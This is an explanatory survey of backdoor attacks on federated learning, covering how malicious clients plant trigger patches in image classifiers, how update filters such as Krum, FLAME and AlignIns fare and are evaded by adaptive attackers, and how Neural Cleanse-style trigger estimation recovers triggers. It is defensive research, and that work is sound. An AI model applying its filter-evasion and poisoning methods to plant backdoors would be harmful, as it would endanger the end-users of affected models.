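# Defending federated models against backdoors after training: estimating the trigger and using it at inference

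## How malicious clients plant a backdoor in a federated model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. These owners, known as clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights to a central server, which combines the changes into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is excellent training data, but much of it is too private to upload.

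Federated training keeps each client's data private, so nobody else can check it, and a malicious client (one under an attacker's control) can train its copy of the model on anything. It can train in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model output the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Most defences try to limit or reject suspicious contributions during training. A smaller group works after training, estimating the trigger from the finished model and giving it to the people who run that model, who can then use it on their own inputs.

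### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the current weights w(t), which are simply a long list of numbers. It picks n clients at random and sends them w(t). Each chosen client i trains from that starting point on its own data, ends up with slightly different weights, and returns the difference, its update Δi. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the old weights:

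w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/n) Σ Δi

The sum runs over the n clients of that round. A common research set-up has 100 clients, of whom 10 take part in each round. Real populations are larger. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, also includes a word-prediction task with 83,293 clients and 100 per round.

McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client in proportion to its number of training examples. The formula above weights all clients equally, which Dao and colleagues argue is more secure because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

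Averaging the weights of neural networks often produces nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting weights, and the average of the two performed badly. When they started both networks from the same random weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. In every federated round, clients start from the same weights, w(t). The malicious client does too, so its contribution combines with the global model as readily as any other client's.

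### What the server sees

In the plain version of the algorithm, the server receives each client's update but not the data behind it, and it has no record of whether the client ran the prescribed training. A poisoned update may not stand out, because honest updates also differ a great deal when the distribution of data varies from one client to the next. For example, an honest client whose photographs are nearly all of dogs will send an unusual update. The literature calls such data non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) distinguishes unevenness in the labels, in the features and in the quantity of data.

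*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced backdoors to this setting, points out that the main reason to train on many people's devices is to capture their diversity. A server that rejected every unusual update would lose much of that diversity.

Many systems hide even the individual updates from the server, because an update can leak private data. For example, a language model commonly has at least one weight per vocabulary word that changes only if the client typed that word, so the update's non-zero entries show which words the client recently typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a protocol that hides each update with random masks that cancel in pairs. Suppose the same entry is 3 in client A's update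 and 5 in client B's. The two clients privately agree on a random number, such as 40, which A adds and B subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35, which it adds to get the correct total of 8 without learning either original value. Every pair of clients does the same for every entry, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks uniformly random. The protocol also includes steps to handle phones that drop out partway through a round.

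Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the clients' combined update. *DisAgg* (2026) describes protecting individual contributions as a central design requirement for practical federated systems, but this protection also covers malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that, under secure aggregation, the server cannot tell whether a sum includes a malicious update or who sent it, and *CQSA* (2026) notes the same limit on detecting misbehaviour. A defence that inspects individual updates therefore requires the operator to give up some privacy or find a cleverer protocol.

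### The trigger

Backdoor attacks were used before anyone applied them to federated models. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces them to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. In an example from *Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a yellow square in the corner of any traffic sign makes the model read the sign as a speed limit.

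A formula covers all triggers of this patch type. Write x for the original image, p for the pattern, and m for the mask, which fixes where the pattern goes and how strongly it covers what lies beneath. The triggered image is

x' = (1−m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask takes values between 0 and 1. Where m = 0 the image stays as it was; where m = 1 the pattern replaces it completely. In between, the two blend: at a pixel with brightness 0.5, a pattern value of 1.0 and a mask value of 0.2 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. In the version that Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, set out, the mask has a single value per pixel, shared by all colour channels, while the pattern has its own value for each channel.

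Images in the widely used CIFAR-10 collection are 32×32 pixels, so a 4×4 patch covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, or about 1.6%. The mask is 1 on those 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008, where the values of p have no effect. Dao and colleagues use a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, which covers under 2.5% of the image.

Some triggers don't fit the formula. Bagdasaryan and colleagues focused on backdoors that respond to natural features of a scene, such as a racing stripe on a car, without any edited pixels. But patches are the standard case in image experiments, and trigger estimation was first built for them.

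### Why ordinary tests miss it

A malicious client trains on triggered examples and also on ordinary ones with correct labels, because a model that performs badly will not be deployed. In *FAROS* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class and performs indistinguishably from an honest model on all other inputs.

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate measure these conditions. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, excluding those already in the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) define it this way in *SoK*. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures in ten equal classes. Excluding the 1,000 pictures in the target class leaves 9,000. If the model assigns 8,100 of these to the target class when they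 carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%.

Including pictures from the target class when measuring an attack's success can inflate its score. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the target class was "bird", and an attack that had failed completely still scored 10% because a tenth of the pictures were birds.

Clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting attack success. Lian and colleagues ran the same attack, with four malicious clients among a hundred, against several training-time defences on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Under one defence, the model had 89.0% clean accuracy and a 66.2% attack success rate. Under another, it had 88.4% clean accuracy and a 1.4% attack success rate. Anyone choosing by clean accuracy alone would have picked the model with the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, two defences gave clean accuracies of 86.6% and 86.5%, but attack success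 rates of 71.5% and 20.6%.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no realistic hope of finding it by guessing, although a backdoored model may well respond to patches similar to the trigger. A 4×4 colour patch has 48 values, each with 256 possible levels, which makes about 10^115 patterns for a single position. A defender therefore needs some way to use the model's responses to guide the search.

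### Dilution and repetition

In a round with ten clients, averaging shrinks a single malicious update to a tenth of its size. Later rounds weaken the backdoor further, because honest clients train on data that doesn't reinforce it.

A toy calculation shows the two effects together. Let s be the strength of the backdoor in the global model, from 0 (no trace) to 1 (as strong as in the malicious client's own copy). A malicious client trains its copy to strength 1, so its update is 1 − s. Suppose each honest client's training removes a tenth of the backdoor's current strength, an update of −0.1s. The averaging formula with n = 10 then gives the new value of s.

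| Malicious clients taking part | s after round 1 | s after round 5 | s after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in round 1 only | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| One, in every round | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Two, in every round | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The effect of a malicious client taking part once fades, but repeated participation strengthens the backdoor until the gain in each round equals the loss, at about 0.53 with one malicious client per round and 0.71 with two. Real networks behave less smoothly. In several of Lian and colleagues' set-ups, the backdoor either took hold or failed depending on the random seed. The general pattern still matches what researchers observe. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancels most of the contribution of an attacker who merely trains on poisoned data, so such an attacker must be selected often. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning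 via Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a global model that quickly forgets the backdoor when attackers are few, and NIST states that most federated backdoors disappear unless the compromised clients take part regularly.

How often malicious clients take part depends partly on chance. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random each round, one malicious client will appear in 20 of 200 rounds on average, and four will send 80 updates in total. Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers with the same trigger raised the attack success rate in every run of every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. The number of attackers seems to matter mainly because it increases the number of malicious updates. In their partial replication of an earlier attack, the success rate with one malicious client contributing four times was within 6.1 percentage points of the rate with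 four malicious clients contributing once each.

Dilution is still not a safeguard, because an attacker controls the update itself as well as the data behind it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who exploits this can implant a backdoor in a single round. Forgetting doesn't help either if the malicious clients are still present near the end of training. Lian and colleagues separate exposure (success while malicious updates keep arriving) from persistence (success after they stop), and complain that many studies report only exposure. For a defence that starts after training, the distinction matters only because it affects what remains in the weights when training ends.

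### The threat model

Most papers assume that the attacker fully controls one or more clients, including their data, their training procedure and the weights they send, and can change any of these from round to round. Malicious clients may work together, and they receive the global model whenever the server sends it out, so they can study it as closely as any defender can. The attacker does not control the server, the averaging rule or the training of honest clients. Most papers also assume an honest server, whose operator follows the protocol and wants to keep backdoors out.

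The backdoor harms end-users, meaning anyone who runs the finished model on their own inputs, when one of those inputs carries the trigger. They may never have taken part in training. If the trigger is a patch, someone has to add it by editing an image file or perhaps by sticking something on a road sign.

Researchers disagree on several assumptions that affect how good a defence looks. *FAROS* assumes that honest clients are the majority in every round's selection. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the server's aggregation rule, whereas Li and colleagues want defences to withstand adaptive attackers, who know the defence and plan around it. Assuming an adaptive attacker is safer for anything that operators publish or hand out to clients. Some defences also give the server a small, trusted set of clean data, which Dao and colleagues say contradicts the privacy that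 federated learning is supposed to provide.

NIST calls poisoning attacks difficult to mount in practice because they require control over the training process, but federated learning gives every client some of that control by design. The real incidents NIST lists (a chatbot, a spam filter, and a malware-scanning service) did not involve federated learning.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest a defender can intervene is during training, by filtering updates: rejecting, down-weighting or clipping those that look suspicious. Filtering can prevent the backdoor from forming, and it may identify the malicious client if the server sees individual updates. But it must handle uneven client data, and its usual form conflicts with secure aggregation.

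After training, the defender can examine the finished model. This doesn't require individual updates, so secure aggregation is no obstacle. Any backdoor is in a fixed set of weights, which the defender can search for a trigger or try to repair. However, the defender usually lacks the clean examples needed for this work, because they remain with the clients, some of whom may be malicious.

The last opportunity to stop a backdoor comes when an end-user runs the model on an input. Even if all earlier defences failed, a defence at this point can screen the input, alter it or check the prediction. It must work on one input at a time, require no more computation than the end-user's device can handle, and avoid causing errors on the great majority of inputs, which carry no trigger. An end-user who already has an estimate of the trigger knows which pixels to suspect.

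## Filtering client updates during training

An update filter that rejects every malicious update keeps the backdoor out of the global model's weights. Later defences cannot do this, because they start from weights that may already contain a backdoor. Filters differ mainly in how they distinguish malicious updates from honest ones.

### Distance between updates

Krum, a rule from 2017, relies on honest updates lying close together. The server supplies n updates and a number f, the most malicious clients it expects in the round. For each update Δi, Krum finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it, a set N(i), and adds up the squared distances:

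score(i) = Σ ‖Δi − Δj‖², summed over every j in N(i)

Under Krum, the server applies only the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. According to *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones, so with 20 clients it can allow for at most eight malicious ones.

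Suppose a model has only two weights, five clients send updates, and f = 1. Each update's score is then the sum of the distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, (1, 0) | 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Honest, (1.1, 0.1) | 0.02 + 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Honest, (0.9, −0.1) | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Honest with rare data, (0, 1) | 1.49 + 2.00 | 3.49 |
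| Malicious, (1, 0.3) | 0.05 + 0.09 | 0.14 |

Krum picks (1, 0), which is honest, and discards the updates from the other four clients. Multi-Krum, if it keeps the best four, drops the honest client with rare data and keeps the attacker. The four updates it keeps average (1.00, 0.075), whereas the four honest updates average (0.75, 0.25). Multi-Krum works as designed here, because the malicious update is closer to the other updates than the unusual honest one is. An attacker who knows roughly what honest updates look like can arrange this.

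### The middle value of each weight

Two other rules treat every weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each weight. The trimmed mean removes a set number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Neither rule rejects a client as a whole, so neither identifies the attacker.

In the example, the values for the second weight are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with 0.3 coming from the malicious client. The median is 0.1, but would have been 0.05 without that client. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end cuts −0.1 and 1, both honest, and averages the other three to get 0.13. These rules limit the influence of extreme values, but a malicious client can still move each result a little by staying inside the honest range. Fenaux and colleagues attacked a related rule, the median of means, which averages random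 groups of updates and then takes the median of the group averages. Each weight shifted only slightly, but across the whole network the shifts added up to a large move in the attacker's direction.

### Direction

An update also has a direction, and several filters compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

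In FLTrust, the server trains the current global model on a small trusted dataset and compares each client's update with the resulting update. The similarity between them determines the client's weight in the average, with negative similarities counted as zero. FLTrust also rescales every client's update to the length of the server's, so a malicious client gains nothing by enlarging its update. If the server's update in the example were (1, 0), the malicious client would get a weight of 0.96 and the honest client with rare data would get 0.

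FLTrust does not need most clients to be honest. However, Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates*, point out that the server's trusted data must be representative of the clients' data. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may deviate from the protocol in any way.)

FLAME groups the updates by cosine similarity and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the rest, shortening any that are longer than the median length, and adds random noise to the model to mask what remains of a backdoor. In the example, the median length is 1 and the malicious update has length 1.04, so clipping barely shortens it. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of FLAME. Its steps address updates in unusual directions, large updates and small numbers of attackers, but many attackers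 who each deviate slightly could still get through.

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), Xu, Zhang and Hu propose AlignIns, which uses direction in finer detail. The server computes two figures for each client's update. The first is the update's cosine similarity to the current global weights. For the second, the server takes a majority vote on whether the clients' updates would raise or lower each weight. It then computes the share of the largest 30% of entries in the client's update whose signs agree with the vote.

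The server measures how unusual each client's figure is by subtracting the median across all clients and dividing by the standard deviation. With a median of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the client at 0.8 scores −2.5. By default, AlignIns discards any update that scores below −1 or above 1 on either figure. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

That cut-off is so strict that, if the figures followed a bell curve, about a third of updates would fail each test even with no attacker. Clean accuracy still fell only slightly when Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 images distributed evenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious. Averaged over three attacks, it fell from 89.5% to 88.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 61.7% to 2.2%. One of these attacks succeeded more often against Multi-Krum (97.5%) than against plain averaging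 with no filter (67.6%). When client data was uneven, AlignIns needed all its parts. The sign check alone left the attack success rate at 94.1%, and the comparison with the global weights alone left it at 77.6%. Using both lowered it to 47.0%, and adding the clipping step lowered it to 1.7%.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the output of AlignIns and the average of the honest updates. The proof requires that fewer than a third of clients are malicious and that honest clients differ by a limited amount. The bound loosens as the share of malicious clients or the differences among honest clients grow. Any error carries over to the next round, because every client starts it from the affected weights. Even a small distance doesn't rule out a backdoor. Certified training instead aims to prove that the model's predictions cannot change.

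These rules don't run the model on triggered images to find out what it has learned from an update, except for FilterFL, which filters with an estimated trigger.

### How many attackers, and how similar the honest clients

All these filters except FLTrust use the majority of clients to define normal behaviour. If malicious clients outnumber honest ones, the honest updates become the outliers. Researchers therefore assume an honest majority, and often something stricter, like Krum's condition or the one-third limit in the AlignIns proof. An attacker who can register enough fake clients can violate any of these assumptions.

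The limit also has to hold among the clients the server draws in each round. With ten clients per round, Krum can tolerate at most three malicious ones. Even if only 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random draw of ten will include four or more of them in about 11% of rounds, or about 33 rounds out of 300. If 10 of the 100 are malicious, this happens in fewer than 1% of rounds.

Uneven client data undermines the other assumption, that honest updates resemble one another. In *Buffer is All You Need*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared evenly distributed data with five kinds of uneven data, using 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, FLAME held a simple patch attack to 3.2% success with even data and to between 5.1% and 18.6% with uneven data. FLTrust did well in most cases but failed badly in one, where malicious clients enlarged their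 updates and clients held very different amounts of data. The attack's success rate was 48.0% in that case, compared with 0.9% with even data.

### Filtering updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, FLAME and AlignIns need. In the two-weight example, the server would receive only the total, (4, 1.3), which infinitely many sets of five updates could produce.

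One way around this is for clients to prove facts about their hidden updates with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Fenaux and colleagues note that clients can efficiently prove that an update is no longer than a set limit. That is enough for norm clipping, which caps the length of every update. A more ambitious proof would show that the client trained correctly, but Bendoukha and colleagues explain that this doesn't stop data poisoning, because a client that runs the prescribed training on poisoned data still produces a valid proof.

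Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Earlier researchers ran median-based rules this way, but these rules require sorting, which is slow on encrypted data and scales badly with the number of clients. Bendoukha and colleagues avoid sorting by using a small classifier that recognises malicious updates.

The server trains this classifier in advance on updates it generates itself. It simulates ordinary training many times and, at each step, also produces a malicious version of the update. For backdoors, this version uses a random trigger and target class. During the real training, clients encrypt their models before sending them. The server computes each encrypted update, takes one layer of it, compresses that layer to eight numbers for the backdoor filter, and runs the classifier, all under encryption. The classifier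 outputs an encrypted weight between 0 and 1, close to 0 for a suspicious update. The server multiplies each client's contribution by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the total. Only the aggregated model is decrypted, which requires several clients because each holds only a share of the key.

Bendoukha and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs with ten clients, five of them malicious, which violates the usual assumption that most clients are honest. The filter kept the attack success rate below 25%, whereas the backdoor worked almost perfectly without it. Clean accuracy with the filter was about five points lower than in a run without attackers. Filtering and aggregation took about eight seconds on a laptop processor. Refreshing the encrypted data took another 23 seconds, but the server can do this while clients are training.

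The result is more encouraging on speed than on security, because the classifier was trained on 10,000 images from the same traffic-sign collection the clients used, and on small patch triggers much like the one it had to detect. The test would be harder if the server had no similar data or the attacker used a different kind of trigger.

### How the filters compare under the same attack

Researchers usually test filters in their own set-ups, so results are hard to compare. Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark to run many attacks and filters under the same conditions. In the main tests, 10% of clients are malicious, client data is uneven, and the server has no clean data. The model first trains without attackers until it converges. Over the next 300 rounds, malicious clients attack whenever the server selects them.

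The table gives attack success rates for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters split by writer. For the repeated attack, the rates are averages over the last 30 attack rounds. In the single-round attack, malicious clients join only one round but enlarge their updates. The last column comes from separate training runs with no attack. Robust learning rate, also in the table, reverses the change to any weight where the signs of the clients' updates disagree too much.

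| Rule | Repeated attack, CIFAR-10 | Repeated attack, FEMNIST | Single-round attack, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 65.2% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 26.4% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 85.6% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 66.9% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

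Krum held against the repeated attack on both datasets but lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points, and it failed against the single-round attack on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues attribute the failure to the enlarged malicious updates being similar to one another, which gives them low scores. The trimmed mean held against the single-round attack but did worse than no filter under the repeated attack. It also made the backdoor fade faster. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 50% for 20 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 263 under plain averaging. Robust learning rate was the only rule in the table to do well in all three attack columns, but its model had 27.9% accuracy, which is too low for most uses.

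FLAME did badly against the repeated attack on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 84.2%, and only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. If it had rejected updates at random, at least 10% would have been malicious on average, because every round counted had at least one malicious update among its ten. FLAME also rejected 39.3% of updates in rounds without an attacker. The attack success rate was much lower with Multi-Krum, at 12.2%, but Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

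Lyu and colleagues reported attack success rates for FLAME that were all below 20%, in a set-up with twice the share of malicious clients. The two groups also used different networks and poisoned different shares of the malicious clients' data, among other differences. A low attack success rate in one set-up does not reliably predict a low rate in another. BackFed's comparison does not include FLTrust or AlignIns. Their best results come from experiments by people who proposed them or who proposed a rival method.

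Every filter in the benchmark performed poorly against triggers that attackers tune to the current global model. Against the strongest such attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 100% under every filter except robust learning rate, where it was 60.8%. Filtering may be the wrong defense against these triggers because it can't remove weaknesses that come from honest training. Dao and colleagues found that the triggers succeeded up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had begun poisoning the model, because they exploit features that the model already associates with the target class.

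### Attackers who know the filter

Fenaux and colleagues assumed an attacker who, unlike BackFed's, knows the filter and its settings and sees every honest update in a round before submitting its own. A real attacker could not normally learn this much, so passing their test gives more confidence in a filter, though one that fails may still work in practice.

Fenaux and colleagues begin with how far an attacker's updates deviate from honest ones. Filters catch large deviations and miss small ones. Fine-tuning, which means training the aggregated model a little further on clean data, erases the weak backdoors that small deviations plant but cannot remove strong ones without damaging the model. Either method alone leaves a range of deviations in which an attacker can succeed. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of filter and fine-tuning method eliminate this range when combined.

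The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning, which is 4% of the training data. A defence counted as holding if the attack success rate stayed below 50%. One of the filters, Multi-Metrics, ranks updates by three measures of distance and direction and keeps the best 30%.

| Filter | Malicious clients needed to break it | Result with fine-tuning added | Attack success with fine-tuning | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning |
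|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | Holds at 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | Holds at 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Holds at 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | Breaks at 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | Breaks at 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Without fine-tuning, a single malicious client achieved 97.3% attack success against Krum, which did so well against BackFed's repeated attack. One malicious client also defeated fine-tuning alone. The three successful combinations remained effective with 40% of clients malicious, as well as with uneven data and on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, they lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 10 points from the undefended model's 84.6%.

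Some of these results show only partial protection, since the Multi-Metrics combination still let more than a third of triggered inputs through. The attacks may also have been weaker than they could be. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks they had built against each filter, arguing that an attack that is optimal against a filter is also optimal against that filter plus fine-tuning. They don't prove that their attacks were optimal against the filters alone, so an attacker who designs for the combination might do better. They also worked out an attack on AlignIns but left testing it to future work.

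## Estimating a trigger from a trained model

A backdoor that gets past the filters remains in the finished model's weights, where anyone with a copy of the model can look for it. The usual method is trigger estimation, also called trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign inputs of every kind to one class. Researchers developed it for models that one party had trained in one place. Most later versions build on the one introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019).

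### A short path to the target class

Suppose a clean model sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds. Making it classify every cat and dog as a bird normally takes a large edit to the pictures, because the edit has to override whatever makes each one look like a cat or a dog. If an attacker has instead trained the model to classify any picture with a certain 4×4 patch as a bird, changing those 16 pixels is enough.

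For a class t, δ(t) is the size of the smallest change that moves inputs from all the other classes into t. If class t has a trigger of size |T|, then δ(t) ≤ |T|, because adding the trigger is one such change. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so δ for the target class should be far below δ for any other class. Neural Cleanse estimates δ for every class and checks whether one is abnormally small, so the defender doesn't need to know beforehand which class is the target or whether there is a backdoor.

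### Searching for the mask and pattern

For each class t, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

mean over x of ℓ(f((1−m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) + λ|m|

Here x runs over a set of clean images, and the expression inside f is the usual formula for adding a trigger. The model f turns the triggered image into a probability for each class. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability for class t, so it is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.1 when it is 90%. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, which measures how much of the image the trigger covers, and λ sets how much weight the trigger's size gets relative to its effectiveness.

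The defender starts from an arbitrary mask m and pattern p, adds them to a batch of clean images and runs the model. Keeping the model's weights fixed, the defender then uses the same calculus as in training to work out how to adjust each value of m and p to lower the total. The defender makes a small adjustment and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

The two terms trade off at every pixel. With λ = 0.01, a fully covered pixel adds 0.01 to the total, so the search uncovers it if that would raise the average loss by only 0.002, but keeps it covered if the loss would rise by 0.05. A very large λ would shrink the mask until it changed no predictions, while a very small λ would leave the mask large. Wang and colleagues therefore adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger moved more than 99% of the clean images into class t, which also makes mask sizes comparable between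 classes.

A search of this kind can work because patches similar to the trigger usually activate the backdoor too. If the model responded only to the exact trigger, the search would fail because nothing would guide it through some 10^115 possible patches. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs, which makes the trigger easier to find with a gradient-based search.

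### The outlier test

The search returns a mask for every class, even if the model has no backdoor, because a large enough change will move images into any class. The defender must therefore decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse judges this by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median.

For example, ten classes might have mask sizes of 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 6, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11, and their median is 6. For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying this median distance by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation. The smallest mask scores 79/(1.4826 × 6) ≈ 8.9, far above the threshold of 2, and the next smallest scores 1.0. A mask far larger than the median isn't flagged, because only small masks suggest a backdoor.

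The mean and standard deviation would give a much weaker signal. The mask of 20 would pull the mean down to 92 and push the standard deviation up to about 26, so its score would be only 2.8. Medians resist this distortion as long as most classes are clean. In a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, Wang and colleagues found that the test worked poorly once more than eight classes had their own backdoors, even though the search still recovered a correct trigger for each of them.

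### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They built four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from the earlier Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to strongly activate a few chosen neurons inside the network. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

All six models had a class that scored above 3, and no class in the matching clean models reached 2. The test flagged the true target class every time. In a model that recognises 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets, and in a Trojan Attack model it flagged one. Some false alarms are expected with so many classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would cross the threshold by chance. But the clean version of the face model had none, so the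 curve is only a rough guide.

The next table compares the attackers' triggers with the estimates. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger, and divided the number of neurons that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's mask size | Estimated mask size | Neuron overlap |
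|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces (Trojan Attack, watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

### Why a working estimate may look different

Every estimated trigger in these experiments succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, often slightly outperforming the attacker's own trigger. In the first four models, the estimated trigger also appeared in the right corner, though some pixels were missing or the wrong colour. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was much smaller than the original.

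The estimated trigger can differ from the attacker's because the objective rewards a trigger only for working and for being small. A model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the patch, in which case a slightly different patch works better. The size penalty also removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need. The Trojan Attack excites a few neurons so strongly that it seems to have made the attacked models respond to many other patterns, and the search finds the smallest of these.

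To decide whether a model has a backdoor, a defender needs only an estimate that works. Anyone who wants to use the estimate against the attacker's trigger needs more. Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that the estimated trigger excited in one Trojan Attack model, which cut the estimate's success rate to 10.1%. The attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. An end-user who covers up the pixels in the estimated mask has a similar problem if the real patch is elsewhere. (Neural Cleanse's own filter for incoming images compares neuron activity instead of pixels.)

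### What later estimators changed

Trigger estimation has held up well as a way to find backdoors. Reese and colleagues, who review a multi-year US intelligence research programme, call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's detection contests. Later estimators mostly tried to improve the search, cover more kinds of trigger or reduce the computation needed.

One weakness of the original search is that |m| is a sum, so a mask with a small total can still slightly change most of the pixels. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on a clean CIFAR-10 model in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. Neural Cleanse's trigger for making the model classify planes as dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded 66% of the time, while theirs altered 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time.

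They attribute the problem to multiplying the mask m by the pattern p. Where the mask value is 0.01, changing the pattern by 0.1 changes the image by only 0.001, so the search gets almost no information about what the pattern should be there and can settle on a poor solution. Their method, called Pixel in later comparisons, has no mask. It gives each colour value one variable for brightening and another for darkening, and the size penalty passes both through a curve that is flat at "no change" and at "full change". Most pixels end up unchanged. On a backdoored model from the US contests, Pixel's trigger altered 86 pixels, while Neural Cleanse's altered 381.

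Neither method can write down a trigger such as a photo filter or a slight warping of the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, responded with FeatureRE, which also constrains the search inside the network's internal features. A year later, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the trigger formula to

x' = φ⁻¹((1−m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p)

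The function φ converts the image into another representation, where the trigger may be a simple pattern, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. Two small neural networks learn these functions while the search adjusts m and p. For a patch, φ leaves the image unchanged, so the formula reduces to the usual one. In tests with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind of trigger, UNICORN's detection accuracy was 97.5% for photo filters, compared with 52.5% for Neural Cleanse, and 92.5% for feature-space triggers such as warping, compared with 67.5%. Both methods scored 95.0% for triggers in the pixels.

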